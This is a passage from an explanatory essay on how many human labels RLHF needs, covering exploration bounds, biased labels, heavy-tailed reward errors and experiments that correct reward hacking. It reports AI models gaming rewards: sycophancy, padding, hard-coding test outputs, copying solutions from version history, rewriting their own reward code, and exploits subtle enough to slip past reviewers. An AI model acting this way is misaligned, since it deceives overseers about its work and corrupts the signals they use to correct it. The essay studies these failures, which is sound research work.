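rounds, there is a fixed chance that every policy produced falls short of the best by at least 1/8 of a point. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. For β = 0.005, it is 36 billion. The policy isn't exploiting anything during this time. It just never discovers the better response.

The XPO algorithm adds one term to DPO's training loss. The term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the starting policy, which pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried. Trying a new response either improves the policy or produces a label showing that the policy overestimated that response.

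The number of labels XPO needs depends on a quantity called coverability, C, instead of on how rarely the starting policy writes the best response. C is defined by comparing one fixed distribution over responses with every policy in the class, and finding the largest factor by which any policy's probability for any response exceeds the distribution's. C is the smallest value of that factor over all choices of fixed distribution. In the example with two responses, C is at most 2 however unlikely the better response was at the start, because no policy can give a response more than twice the probability that an even split does. For free-form text, the only general upper limit on C is the number of possible responses. XPO therefore avoids needing exponentially many labels only if the policies in the class overlap enough for one distribution to keep the factor small for all of them.

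The number of labels in XPO's guarantee also includes an exponential factor, e^(4·R_max), that SE-POPO removes. This factor is about 490 million when rewards span 5 points and 2 × 10¹⁷ when they span 10, while SE-POPO's corresponding factors are 78,000 and 10 million. XPO draws one response in each pair from the starting policy, which produces the lopsided comparisons that Chen and colleagues warn about. Xie and colleagues chose this design because they found that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm exploring. SE-POPO instead draws one response from a policy that it keeps fixed long enough for exploration to work but replaces before the comparisons become uninformative.

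The evidence that exploration helps real language models is weak. In a three-round test on Llama 3 8B, XPO scored 29.4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same method without the extra term. Xie and colleagues say results can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds, so these gains could be due to chance.

### Objectives fixed in advance

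A chat assistant's responses can at least be sampled and read. An agent that acts in the world produces outcomes that depend on circumstances its designers may not know. Marklund and colleagues derived their minimum number of bits for this situation, and their formula shows where the large numbers come from:

bits ≥ D/p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One coin's bias is the reward below which the designer considers the result a catastrophe, and the other's is roughly the reward from optimizing an objective unrelated to human preferences.

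For example, suppose the catastrophe threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective would earn about 0.01. Then D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with probability above one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about human preferences, which requires at least 2.3 million labels.

Nearly all of this comes from dividing by p. In the simple version of the proof, the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which turns out to be achievable. The objective needs about 2.3 bits for each group because any of them might be the achievable one.

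Marklund and colleagues assume that, given what people truly want, the objective does not depend on the actual environment. Labels collected on the policy's own behaviour break this assumption, because the environment determines which outcomes the policy produces, and therefore which outcomes people label. In the simple version, all of these labels would be about the one achievable group, and the same calculation for that group alone gives a minimum of 2.3 bits. The theorem therefore does not rule out a reward model that people keep correcting.

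For that to help, people must be able to judge an outcome before it does damage. For example, they can read a draft answer before anyone acts on it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs a power grid and is penalized for outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but a label collected after a blackout cannot prevent that blackout.

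### Labels that point the wrong way

All the results so far assume that people's choices favour the better response on average. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment: Why the Gap Always Wins* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to show what happens when they don't, but its main formula doesn't support the conclusion in its subtitle.

In its model, a fraction α of prompts are hard, and people's labels on them are biased by an amount ε. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which responses to the hard prompts are better. The learner doesn't know which world it is in, and guessing wrong costs it γ in average reward. Gaikwad's lower bound on the learner's loss after n labels is

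(γ/4) · exp(−nακ)

where κ is about 8ε² for small ε. The exponential here works in the learner's favour, because the guaranteed loss shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate. Reducing it to a target η takes a number of labels of order log(γ/η)/(αε²). If 1% of prompts are hard, people choose correctly on them 60% of the time (ε = 0.1) and the target is a hundredth of γ, the bound is satisfied at about 4,000 labels.

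Gaikwad also describes a procedure for a learner that can recognize hard prompts, possibly with a separate detector. For the same target, it draws about 23,000 prompts but requests labels only for the hard ones, about 230 in total. If no other factors mattered, biased regions would require few additional labels.

The definitions describe a different problem, though. People favour the truly better response on hard prompts with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. But in the paper's two-response example, the better response also switches between the worlds, so the two changes cancel out and the labels look exactly the same. Suppose the hard prompts are medical questions, each with a confident answer and a cautious one. In the first world, the confident answer is better, and 60% of people choose it. In the second, the cautious answer is better, but only 40% choose it, so 60%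 still choose the confident answer.

No number of labels can distinguish these worlds. Whatever the learner does on a hard prompt is wrong in one of them, so its worst-case loss is at least γ/2 however many labels it collects. Gaikwad's lower bound is still true, but it is far too weak, and the procedure with the detector fails. The calculation of how much each label reveals wrongly assumes that the learner observes whether a label is correct, when it observes only which response the person chose.

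The formulas are right for a different case, in which people favour the better response with probability ½ + ε in both worlds. Averaging removes that ordinary noise, but it makes errors from a consistent bias more likely. If 60% of people prefer the wrong response, one label is right 40% of the time, but the majority of 101 labels is right only 2% of the time.

Better labels can fix this problem even though more of the same labels can't. In the two-world model, one label on a hard prompt from someone who always knows the right answer would show which world is real, because the ordinary labels have the same bias on every hard prompt. Real biases probably vary by subject, so developers would need trusted labels on each kind of mistake. A doctor could check medical answers, a programmer could run the code instead of reading it, and a labeller given more time could check citations. A detector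 for hard prompts would help here, since it would show developers where to use the expensive labels.

Asking a different question can also help when labels are perfectly reliable and so reveal only the order of the outcomes, as in Wang and colleagues' three-outcome example. People could choose between the middle outcome and a coin flip between the other two, which is the choice the policy has to make.

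### Errors that remain in the reward model

Even perfect labels can't correct a reward model that is unable to represent the true reward. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this limitation by the largest error that the best model in the class makes on any prompt and response. In the length example, the best straight line for answers of 50 to 400 words is off by as much as 0.86 points.

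Hong and colleagues give guarantees for learning under a KL penalty that include an explicit term for this error, but their main algorithms need its size in advance. A more flexible reward model can reduce the error but may have a much larger eluder dimension. A developer therefore has to weigh this error, which more labels cannot fix, against the enormous number of labels that a more flexible model might need.

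A low error rate on held-out labels can also be misleading. If a reward model is badly wrong about 1% of the starting policy's responses, a policy that writes only those responses is just 4.6 nats away. Ruling out such a failure within K nats of the starting policy requires an error rate below e^(−K), and checking that alone takes on the order of e^K labels on the starting policy's responses. A few labels on the optimized policy's responses would reveal the failure.

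In both of these examples, a small enough KL budget limits the damage. But even a tiny budget can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence.

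A policy can raise its average score by very rarely writing a response that the reward model enormously overrates. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t². Errors of over a million points then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that writes such a response once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10 points, yet its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the same divergence would allow a gain of less than 0.02 points. The true reward hardly changes, because 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are the same as before.

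Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about the shape of the errors and does not mention labels, but it affects how many are needed. Suppose a policy raises its average score by 10 points by exploiting a million-point error once in 100,000 responses. Someone reading its responses at random would need to read about 69,000 for an even chance of seeing the exploit. A billion-point error used once in 100 million responses would raise the average just as much, and finding it would take a thousand times as many responses. However many random responses people label, some policy could gain those 10 points and probably go unnoticed.

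Kwa and colleagues showed that with light-tailed errors, by contrast, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the errors are independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. They concede that errors in practice don't seem to be independent of the true reward. They also considered an optimizer that, instead of using a KL penalty, keeps only responses that score above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy-tailed errors then drive the true reward back to its starting average as the threshold rises.

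Current reward models don't appear to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues looked at how two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored tens of thousands of text sequences. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also used an optimization method to search directly for sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from its starting point and would gain less than 0.03 points. However, the sequences were short, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

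Where heavy tails occur, the simplest fix is to cap the score. With a cap of 10 points, a response that appears once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.0001 points to the average, so the policy gains almost nothing by using it. Labeling the responses with the highest reward-model scores first would also help, because they would include a rare exploit worth a million points that a random sample would probably miss.

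## Do corrections carry over to new exploits in practice?

In theory, correcting one exploit fixes others if they share the features behind the error and the reward model is constrained on those features. Only experiments can show how often large pretrained networks meet this condition. Some researchers test whether a correction reduces the same exploit on new prompts. For example, they correct padded medical answers and then look for padding in answers about cooking. Others test whether it reduces a different exploit, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). If a correction for padding works on new prompts, developers don't have to label every padded answer. But they still have to find every other kind of exploit unless the same correction reduces those too.

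### The same exploit on new prompts

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran an early test in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. Contractors looked for violent continuations that it accepted, and the researchers retrained it on those continuations. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool that helped to edit the text.

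The corrections carried over to text that nobody had labelled, but they only doubled the time needed to find an attack. If search time roughly measures how rare failures have become, an optimizer could make up for this with little extra optimization. Best-of-n sampling can find exploits that are half as common by drawing twice as many responses, which adds at most 0.69 nats to its KL divergence.

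Later work on reward models generated the corrections automatically. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that reward models can misjudge: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They took existing comparisons in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, in which, for example, a response full of jargon loses to a good plain one. Finally, they compared the models' choices with people's on 100 test questions for each feature.

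The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases came from the corrections, which always made the response with the feature lose. People often like lists, and the original reward models already chose them about as often as people did. People chose sycophantic responses even more often than the original reward models did, so human labels of this kind would have made the reward models more sycophantic.

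Corrections for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that trying to remove length bias can leave a reward model preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they retested a published method that adjusts scores to remove their correlation with length. Across five reward models, the average size of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the prompts in a benchmark. But an optimizer chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, three of them with a stronger correlation with length than before the correction.

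### Searching again after the correction

Prepared test questions can't show which exploits an optimizer will find next. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for new exploits by training an attacker, a policy rewarded for responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Strong disagreement usually means the response is bad and unlike the reward models' training data.

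The researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, marked the attacker's as worse without having people label them, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then trained an attacker against the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. When people judged similar pairs for three large public reward models, they agreed 79% to 100% of the time that the attacker's response was worse.

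Ordinary RLHF was a more independent test because it doesn't look for disagreements between reward models. With human preference data, policies trained against the corrected reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against the original. In a simulation, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that true reward declined later and by less.

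Ordinary optimization seems to find mostly different exploits than the attacker does. In the simulation, a deliberately overtrained policy fooled the reward model on about 8% of training prompts, while the attacker fooled it on 99%. The corrections therefore probably helped against some exploits that the attacker hadn't produced, although Bukharin and colleagues did not sort the exploits by kind.

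The next attacker succeeded less easily, so the reward model cannot have merely memorized the corrections. But adding more than about 1,000 corrections made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacker's responses because they were too similar to one another.

They also found that different reward models had different weaknesses. A model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. One with 70 billion rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and one with 340 billion overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Corrections collected for one reward model may therefore miss the main weaknesses of its replacement.

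Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, measured how much of a known problem comes back when a policy trains against a corrected reward model. They trained their own attacker to exploit a reward model while avoiding detection, retrained the reward model on its responses and then ran RLHF again. With Llama 3.1 8B, this gave the following results:

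| Exploit | Before RLHF | Original reward model | Corrected reward model | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 73% |
| Length | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 184 tokens | 79% |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 46% |

The corrections carried over to new responses in all three cases, but the policy still cheated on nearly a third of programming tasks. Cheating means passing the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

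In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to protect superhuman Go programs from a known trick, in which the opponent lures the program into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The three defences were training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

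Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring trick, so the corrections did not fully carry over even within one kind of exploit. Labelling errors can't explain this, because the rules of Go determine who won. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker failed after two rounds, but a different method might have succeeded.

### From one kind of exploit to another

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found in *reWordBench* that a narrow correction can have broader effects. They trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, then tested it on 28 kinds of edit that should not change which of two responses is better. Besides paraphrasing, these included typos, stray quotation marks and misleading comments in code.

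On ordinary conversations, the edits other than paraphrasing lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and the new model's by 8.3. On reasoning problems, the drops were 21.9 and 16.6 points. The new model was refitted with a penalty for any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase. Adding the paraphrases as extra training examples instead helped less, with a drop of 12.7 points on conversations.

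These figures make the improvement look bigger than it was, because the new model was less accurate on unedited text. Across all the edits, the drop in accuracy caused by editing conversations shrank by 7.4 points. Of those, 4.3 came from higher accuracy on edited text and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the original text. On safety prompts, the new model was less accurate on both edited and original text. Wu and colleagues chose the kinds of edit themselves, without tailoring them to any particular reward model, so an optimizer might find harder ones.

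Beigi and colleagues tested transfer between exploits that policies do learn. They left the reward model unchanged and trained a detector to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During RLHF, they reduced the reward for any response the detector flagged. The table shows how policies behaved when they trained the detector on only one kind of exploit.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length | Cheating on tests |
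|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Cheating | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

The detector trained on sycophancy reduced length nearly as much as the one trained on length, and the reverse was largely true. Neither detector reduced cheating much.

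Even the small reduction in cheating may not be due to transfer. In Beigi and colleagues' main experiments, a model with the same starting rates, trained with an ordinary KL penalty and no detector, cheated 47.9% of the time, slightly less than with either detector trained on another exploit. The KL penalty also reduced sycophancy to 57.6% and length to 271 tokens, close to the results of the detector trained on cheating. The policies trained with detectors had a KL penalty too, so it could explain most of the apparent transfer to and from cheating, but it can't explain the much larger effects between sycophancy and length.

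Exploits can also spread from one task to another. When Beigi and colleagues trained an attacker only to cheat on programming tests, its sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with political sycophancy. They then gave it an unfamiliar task in which it could rewrite the code that calculated its reward, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts. Retraining the model not to game the earlier tasks made this less common but did not eliminate it.

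Some corrections make other exploits worse. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that shortened a policy's average answers from 204 tokens to 170 but also made it overconfident. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while sycophancy didn't change significantly.

Few studies would have detected such a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Twelve reported that the optimized policy's true reward rose, and none of those twelve showed it falling, but they did not track a specified set of other biases. None of the 30 reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere.

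### A few shared errors or many separate ones?

These results fall between the two theoretical extremes. Corrections usually help on responses that nobody has labelled, which rules out anything like a lookup table. But correcting one kind of exploit doesn't reliably correct the rest, so a single shared error can't explain them all. The results best match a reward model with a moderate number of faulty features, each responsible for a family of exploits. Sycophancy and excess length seem to belong to overlapping families, and cheating on programming tests to a separate one.

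The number of labels needed depends heavily on how many families of exploits there are, which nobody knows. If there were 20, and each took 1,000 corrections, a developer would need 20,000 corrections, fewer than a third of the labels in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project. With 2,000 families, the developer would need two million. The experiments can't distinguish between these cases because researchers mostly tested kinds of exploit they already knew about.

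The figure of 1,000 is also uncertain because Bukharin and colleagues added their corrections in large batches and did not count how many each weakness required. They also labelled the corrections automatically, whereas people might need several judgements to settle a less obvious case. The Go results suggest that even one family of exploits can persist after many corrections.

### Exploits that reviewers miss

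Developers can only correct an exploit after noticing it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses this problem in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of its Alignment Project research agenda. AISI says developers respond to cheating on coding tasks by repairing the training environments that allow it, which probably leaves the exploits that are harder to catch. It asks whether theory can describe this process and whether models trained this way will develop increasingly complex exploits. It suggests deliberately flawed benchmarks as one way to study this, since researchers would know which flaws they had planted.

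*Maco-RL* (2026) describes training for AI agents that write software and gives a recent example of such repairs. Instead of solving a task, models sometimes copied an existing solution from the project's version history, leftover build files or a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all of these and protected the test files from changes. Such repairs block particular sources of answers, but they don't lower the reward for copying from a source the developers overlooked.

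In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar cycle for 100 rounds. They rewarded a policy for strategies that scored well under simulated regulations, such as rules for drug patents and credit cards. Whenever the policy found a loophole, they added a written rule against it, and any later strategy that broke the rule earned nothing. In most of the five simulations, the best scores came early, but the policy kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later strategies often worked the same way as earlier ones but appeared to comply with the new rules.

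Liu and colleagues did not retrain the scoring system in this experiment, so it shows the limits of narrow rules rather than of labels. Some exploits were also hard to recognize. When the policy's own model reviewed the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them on average.

A small example shows what happens when some exploits are easier to catch than others. Suppose a policy has 100 exploits available. Ninety are obvious, such as padding, and ten are subtle, such as a real citation that doesn't support the claim. In each round, reviewers have a 50% chance of catching each obvious exploit and a 2% chance of catching each subtle one. Developers correct only the exploits that reviewers catch. On average, this gives:

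| Rounds completed | Obvious exploits left | Subtle exploits left | Subtle share | Caught in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 45 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 9.0 | 76% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 99% | 0.2 |

After ten rounds, about eight of the ten subtle exploits remain. Reviewers by then catch over 99% fewer exploits than they did at first, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

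The optimizer can make this worse by using the remaining exploits more often. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 responses contain an exploit, and 180 of those are obvious. Reviewers catch about 90 of the 200 and miss 110. If the corrections stop the obvious exploits from earning reward and the policy switches entirely to subtle ones, reviewers catch 4 and miss 196, so more exploits reach users unnoticed than before the corrections.

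Automated searches can miss exploits too. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker looks for responses on which two reward models disagree, so it can overlook an exploit that both models wrongly reward. Beigi and colleagues think this is why the method did less well than their own against sycophancy and cheating, since reward models trained on the same data share that data's biases.

If corrections carried over from obvious exploits to subtle ones, the problem would be much smaller. For example, if correcting obvious exploits also removed a fifth of the remaining subtle ones in each of the first five rounds, 2.7 subtle exploits would be left after ten rounds instead of 8.2. None of these experiments measured whether corrections carry over from exploits that people easily catch to ones they usually miss.

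More careful reviewing would help even if corrections didn't carry over to new exploits. If reviewers caught 30% of subtle exploits in each round, an average of 0.3 exploits would remain after ten rounds. At the original rate of 2%, reaching the same point would take about 177 rounds.

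## How many labels are needed when fresh ones are collected during training?

Developers can collect fresh labels after a little optimization, before the policy's responses differ too much from the ones already labeled. Each round then starts with a reward model trained on the kind of response the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their law for a single round of reinforcement learning to calculate the expected gain.

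### Adding up the rounds

The single-round law is R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gain in true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If a developer splits a total distance d into T equal rounds, each round covers d/T and gains (d/T)(α − β log(d/T)). Adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log T)

For the same total distance, T rounds therefore gain βd log T more than one round does. Fresh labels reduce the loss from the β term, which comes mostly from systematic errors on unfamiliar responses. They don't change α, so they don't reduce the effect of random noise in the reward model, which makes the true reward lag behind the score from the start.

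The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d + β log T, is zero. This happens at

d* = T · exp(α/β − 1)

and putting d* back into the formula gives a gain of βd*. Both the distance and the gain at the peak are proportional to T, because the best plan is to run every round to its own peak, and each round then adds the same amount. Since K = d², the number of rounds needed to move the peak out to K nats is

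T = √K · exp(1 − α/β)

If every round uses the same number of labels, the total also grows as √K. With a fixed set of labels and independent rewards, the total grows as e^K. The table assumes α/β = 3 and 1,000 labels per round, both chosen only for illustration.

| Rounds (T) | Total labels | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55 | 7.4β |
| 2 | 2,000 | 220 | 15β |
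| 4 | 4,000 | 870 | 30β |
| 10 | 10,000 | 5,500 | 74β |

The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so the tenth batch of labels supports as much improvement as the first. This would be impossible if the rewards of different responses were independent. Going from 1,000 labels to 4,000 would then raise the label ceiling only from 3.9σ to 4.2σ (for p = 1), whereas the formula predicts four times the gain. The coefficients can therefore stay constant only if each batch improves the reward model's predictions for many unlabelled responses.

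The formula also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of 7.4 take the policy 30 from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based this assumption on their training runs, in which KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the KL divergences added up instead, four rounds would end at 220 nats rather than 870, and the number of rounds would grow in proportion to K, which is faster than √K but much slower than e^K.

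Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds. One reason is that it puts no limit on the gain from splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds, while the KL ceiling limits what any policy can gain within that distance. Very short rounds also depend on the single-round law near the starting policy, where it breaks down. They left finding the maximum to future experiments.

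### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole cycle four times. In each round, a simulated labeller with 7 billion parameters compared the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round included 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and they repeated almost every variant with eight random seeds.

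The variants differed in what they carried over between rounds. The best one trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far but restarted the policy from the original model every time. In the first round, the true reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive at those distances, and the reward model's score was much closer to the true reward. But most variants gained little after the third round, and all still showed slight overoptimization after the fourth.

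One variant threw away the old labels, so each reward model was trained on only 1,000. It also avoided the collapse, even though the first-round reward model that failed had as many labels, so the improvement must have come from labelling a later policy's responses. Keeping all 4,000 labels worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. None of the variants used 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses, so the experiment doesn't show how many offline labels one fresh label is worth.

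Wolf and colleagues also tried to reduce the amount of training by combining old reward models instead of old labels. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores worked almost as well as keeping all the labels.

These results only partly test the formula. When the policy restarts each round, distances don't add up across rounds. Continuing from the previous policy is closer to what the formula describes, and it did badly. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. But the formula's best case assumes that each round stops at the peak, whereas 6,000 steps took many of these policies well past it. By then they had also lost much of the variety in their responses, which limited what later rounds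 could achieve. A developer who stopped each round before the policy passed the peak might do much better.

Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models that influence the data they later learn from. A reward model is stable if labelling the responses of the policy it produces, and then refitting, gives the same reward model. Under certain conditions, repeated refitting approaches a stable model, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If the factor were one half, ten rounds would reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

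RLHF generally doesn't meet the conditions for stability. One condition is that a small change in the reward model must lead to only a small change in the responses, but under reinforcement learning, a slight change in scores can move the policy to a completely different kind of response. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about responses that its policy doesn't write.

### What developers have bought with human labels

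Researchers have collected labels in rounds since at least 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare short video clips of an agent's behaviour. About 700 labels trained simulated robots nearly as well as the true reward did. The team used 5,500 labels for each Atari game, with mixed results. When they instead collected every label at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

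A label count means little unless we know what the labels measured. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to make a language model continue text in a requested style. Their summarization models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied sentences from the source. The labellers liked copied sentences and often disagreed with the researchers about quality.

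Stiennon and colleagues used about the same number of comparisons a year later, but they trained the labellers closely and checked their agreement throughout. They sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. People preferred summaries from a policy with only 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The models were also much larger than before, so better labels weren't the only change.

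In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They also ran a test that Wolf and colleagues' experiment lacks, training one reward model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. People preferred the policy trained against the second reward model, so the later labels were more useful than the early ones they replaced.

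Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Meta's *Llama 2*, in weekly batches over five versions of the chat model. They warned that a reward model's accuracy quickly degrades if it isn't trained on responses from the latest version.

More recent projects have looked for substitutes for paid labels. *WorldPM* used votes from a public question-and-answer site. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check most of its 26 million comparisons.

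| Project | Year | Labels | What they bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 2017 | 700 | Nearly the same performance as with the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 2017 | 5,500 per game | Mixed results |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 2019 | 5,000 | Text in the requested style |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | 60,000 | Summaries that mostly copied the source |
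| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones |
| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | About 160,000 | A general chat assistant |
| Touvron and colleagues | 2023 | Over 1.4 million | Five successive versions of a chat assistant |
| *WorldPM* | 2025 | 15 million pairs ranked by votes | A base model that needs fewer paid labels |
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | 26 million pairs, under 1 million with human involvement | Small reward models that beat much larger ones |

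Between 2017 and 2023, the number of paid labels in a large project grew about 2,000-fold, while the task went from making a simulated robot walk to answering almost any question. The totals also reflect how many labels developers chose to buy, which may be more or fewer than they needed.

### How quickly accuracy improves

It is easier to measure how labels affect a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 labels and found that doubling the number added about 1.1 percentage points. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data:

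accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling D adds one point, which matches the summarization result well. Raising accuracy from 72% to 80% with data alone would take about 200 times as many comparisons, or 17 million.

Doubling the reward model's size added 1.8 points in Stiennon and colleagues' project but only half a point according to Bai and colleagues' formula. Bai and colleagues found that the formula didn't fit reward models trained on the summarization data, where behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

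Noisy labels partly explain why accuracy grows slowly. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single person, so it had little room to improve on this measure. But it still favoured longer summaries more than people did. When people edited summaries to improve them and made them shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

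*WorldPM* shows how much data it can take to correct such a preference. Its reward model quickly learned that longer answers usually get more votes, and soon reached 82% accuracy on pairs where they did. On pairs where the shorter answer had more votes, accuracy began at 57% and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

### Fresh batches in a working product

Meta has since published a more detailed account of this cycle in a product with millions of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, annotators compared new responses, mainly by how engaging they were. The researchers added these labels to the earlier ones, retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train the next version.

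The table shows how well reward models predicted the annotators' choices in three batches from late 2024, before and after the researchers added each batch to the training data. For each comparison, annotators either read a finished conversation and judged the last reply or chatted with the character themselves.

| New batch | Finished conversations, before | After | Live chats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
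| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

The existing reward models did barely better than guessing on the first two new batches from live chats. Training on each new batch improved the reward model a lot on that batch but much less on the next one. It also helped little on earlier batches, though it didn't make the model worse on them. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences.

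The users' prompts and some of the product's features changed between batches along with the policy, so this result may overstate how poorly labels carry over from one policy to the next. The improvement would also look too large if the training data included any of the test comparisons.

Label noise also complicates these figures, because a test with only one label per pair can hide a real improvement. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Further training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed. On the same kind of data with one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy stayed near 59%.

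For training, however, single labels were just as good. A reward model trained on one random label per pair reached 71.0% on the unanimous pairs, and one trained only on unanimous pairs reached 70.9%. Identifying unanimous pairs takes three labels per pair, so a developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to label three times as many pairs once each. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for factual accuracy, which depends less on taste.

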